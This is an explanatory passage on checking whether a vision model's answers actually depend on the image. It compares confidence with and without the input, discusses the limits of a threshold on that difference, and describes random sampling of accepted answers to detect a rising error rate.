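| Case | Confidence with the image | Confidence in the same answer without it | Difference |
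|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Photograph of a dog in dense fog | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Clear photograph of a red stop sign | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

A threshold on the difference would correctly accept the clear dog and reject the foggy one, but it would also reject the stop sign. To accept answers like the one about the stop sign safely, the developer has to use labelled examples to find out which kinds of question the model can answer from prior knowledge.

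A large difference doesn't show that the answer is right either. A false passage can change a model's answer just as a true one can, and another patient's clear X-ray may change the diagnosis. The comparison works best when the evidence has become useless, and less well when it is misleading or only partly damaged.

None of these methods measures the error rate in use, which requires checking a random sample of the accepted answers against the truth. In the threshold example, a sample of 100 accepted answers would contain one error on average before the change and seven or eight after it. If the developer investigates whenever a sample contains at least four errors, they have a 95% chance of catching the change and a 2% chance of a false alarm when all the inputs are clear. The developer can't do this if the truth is too hard to find, as it would be for an unreadable photograph with no better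 copy.
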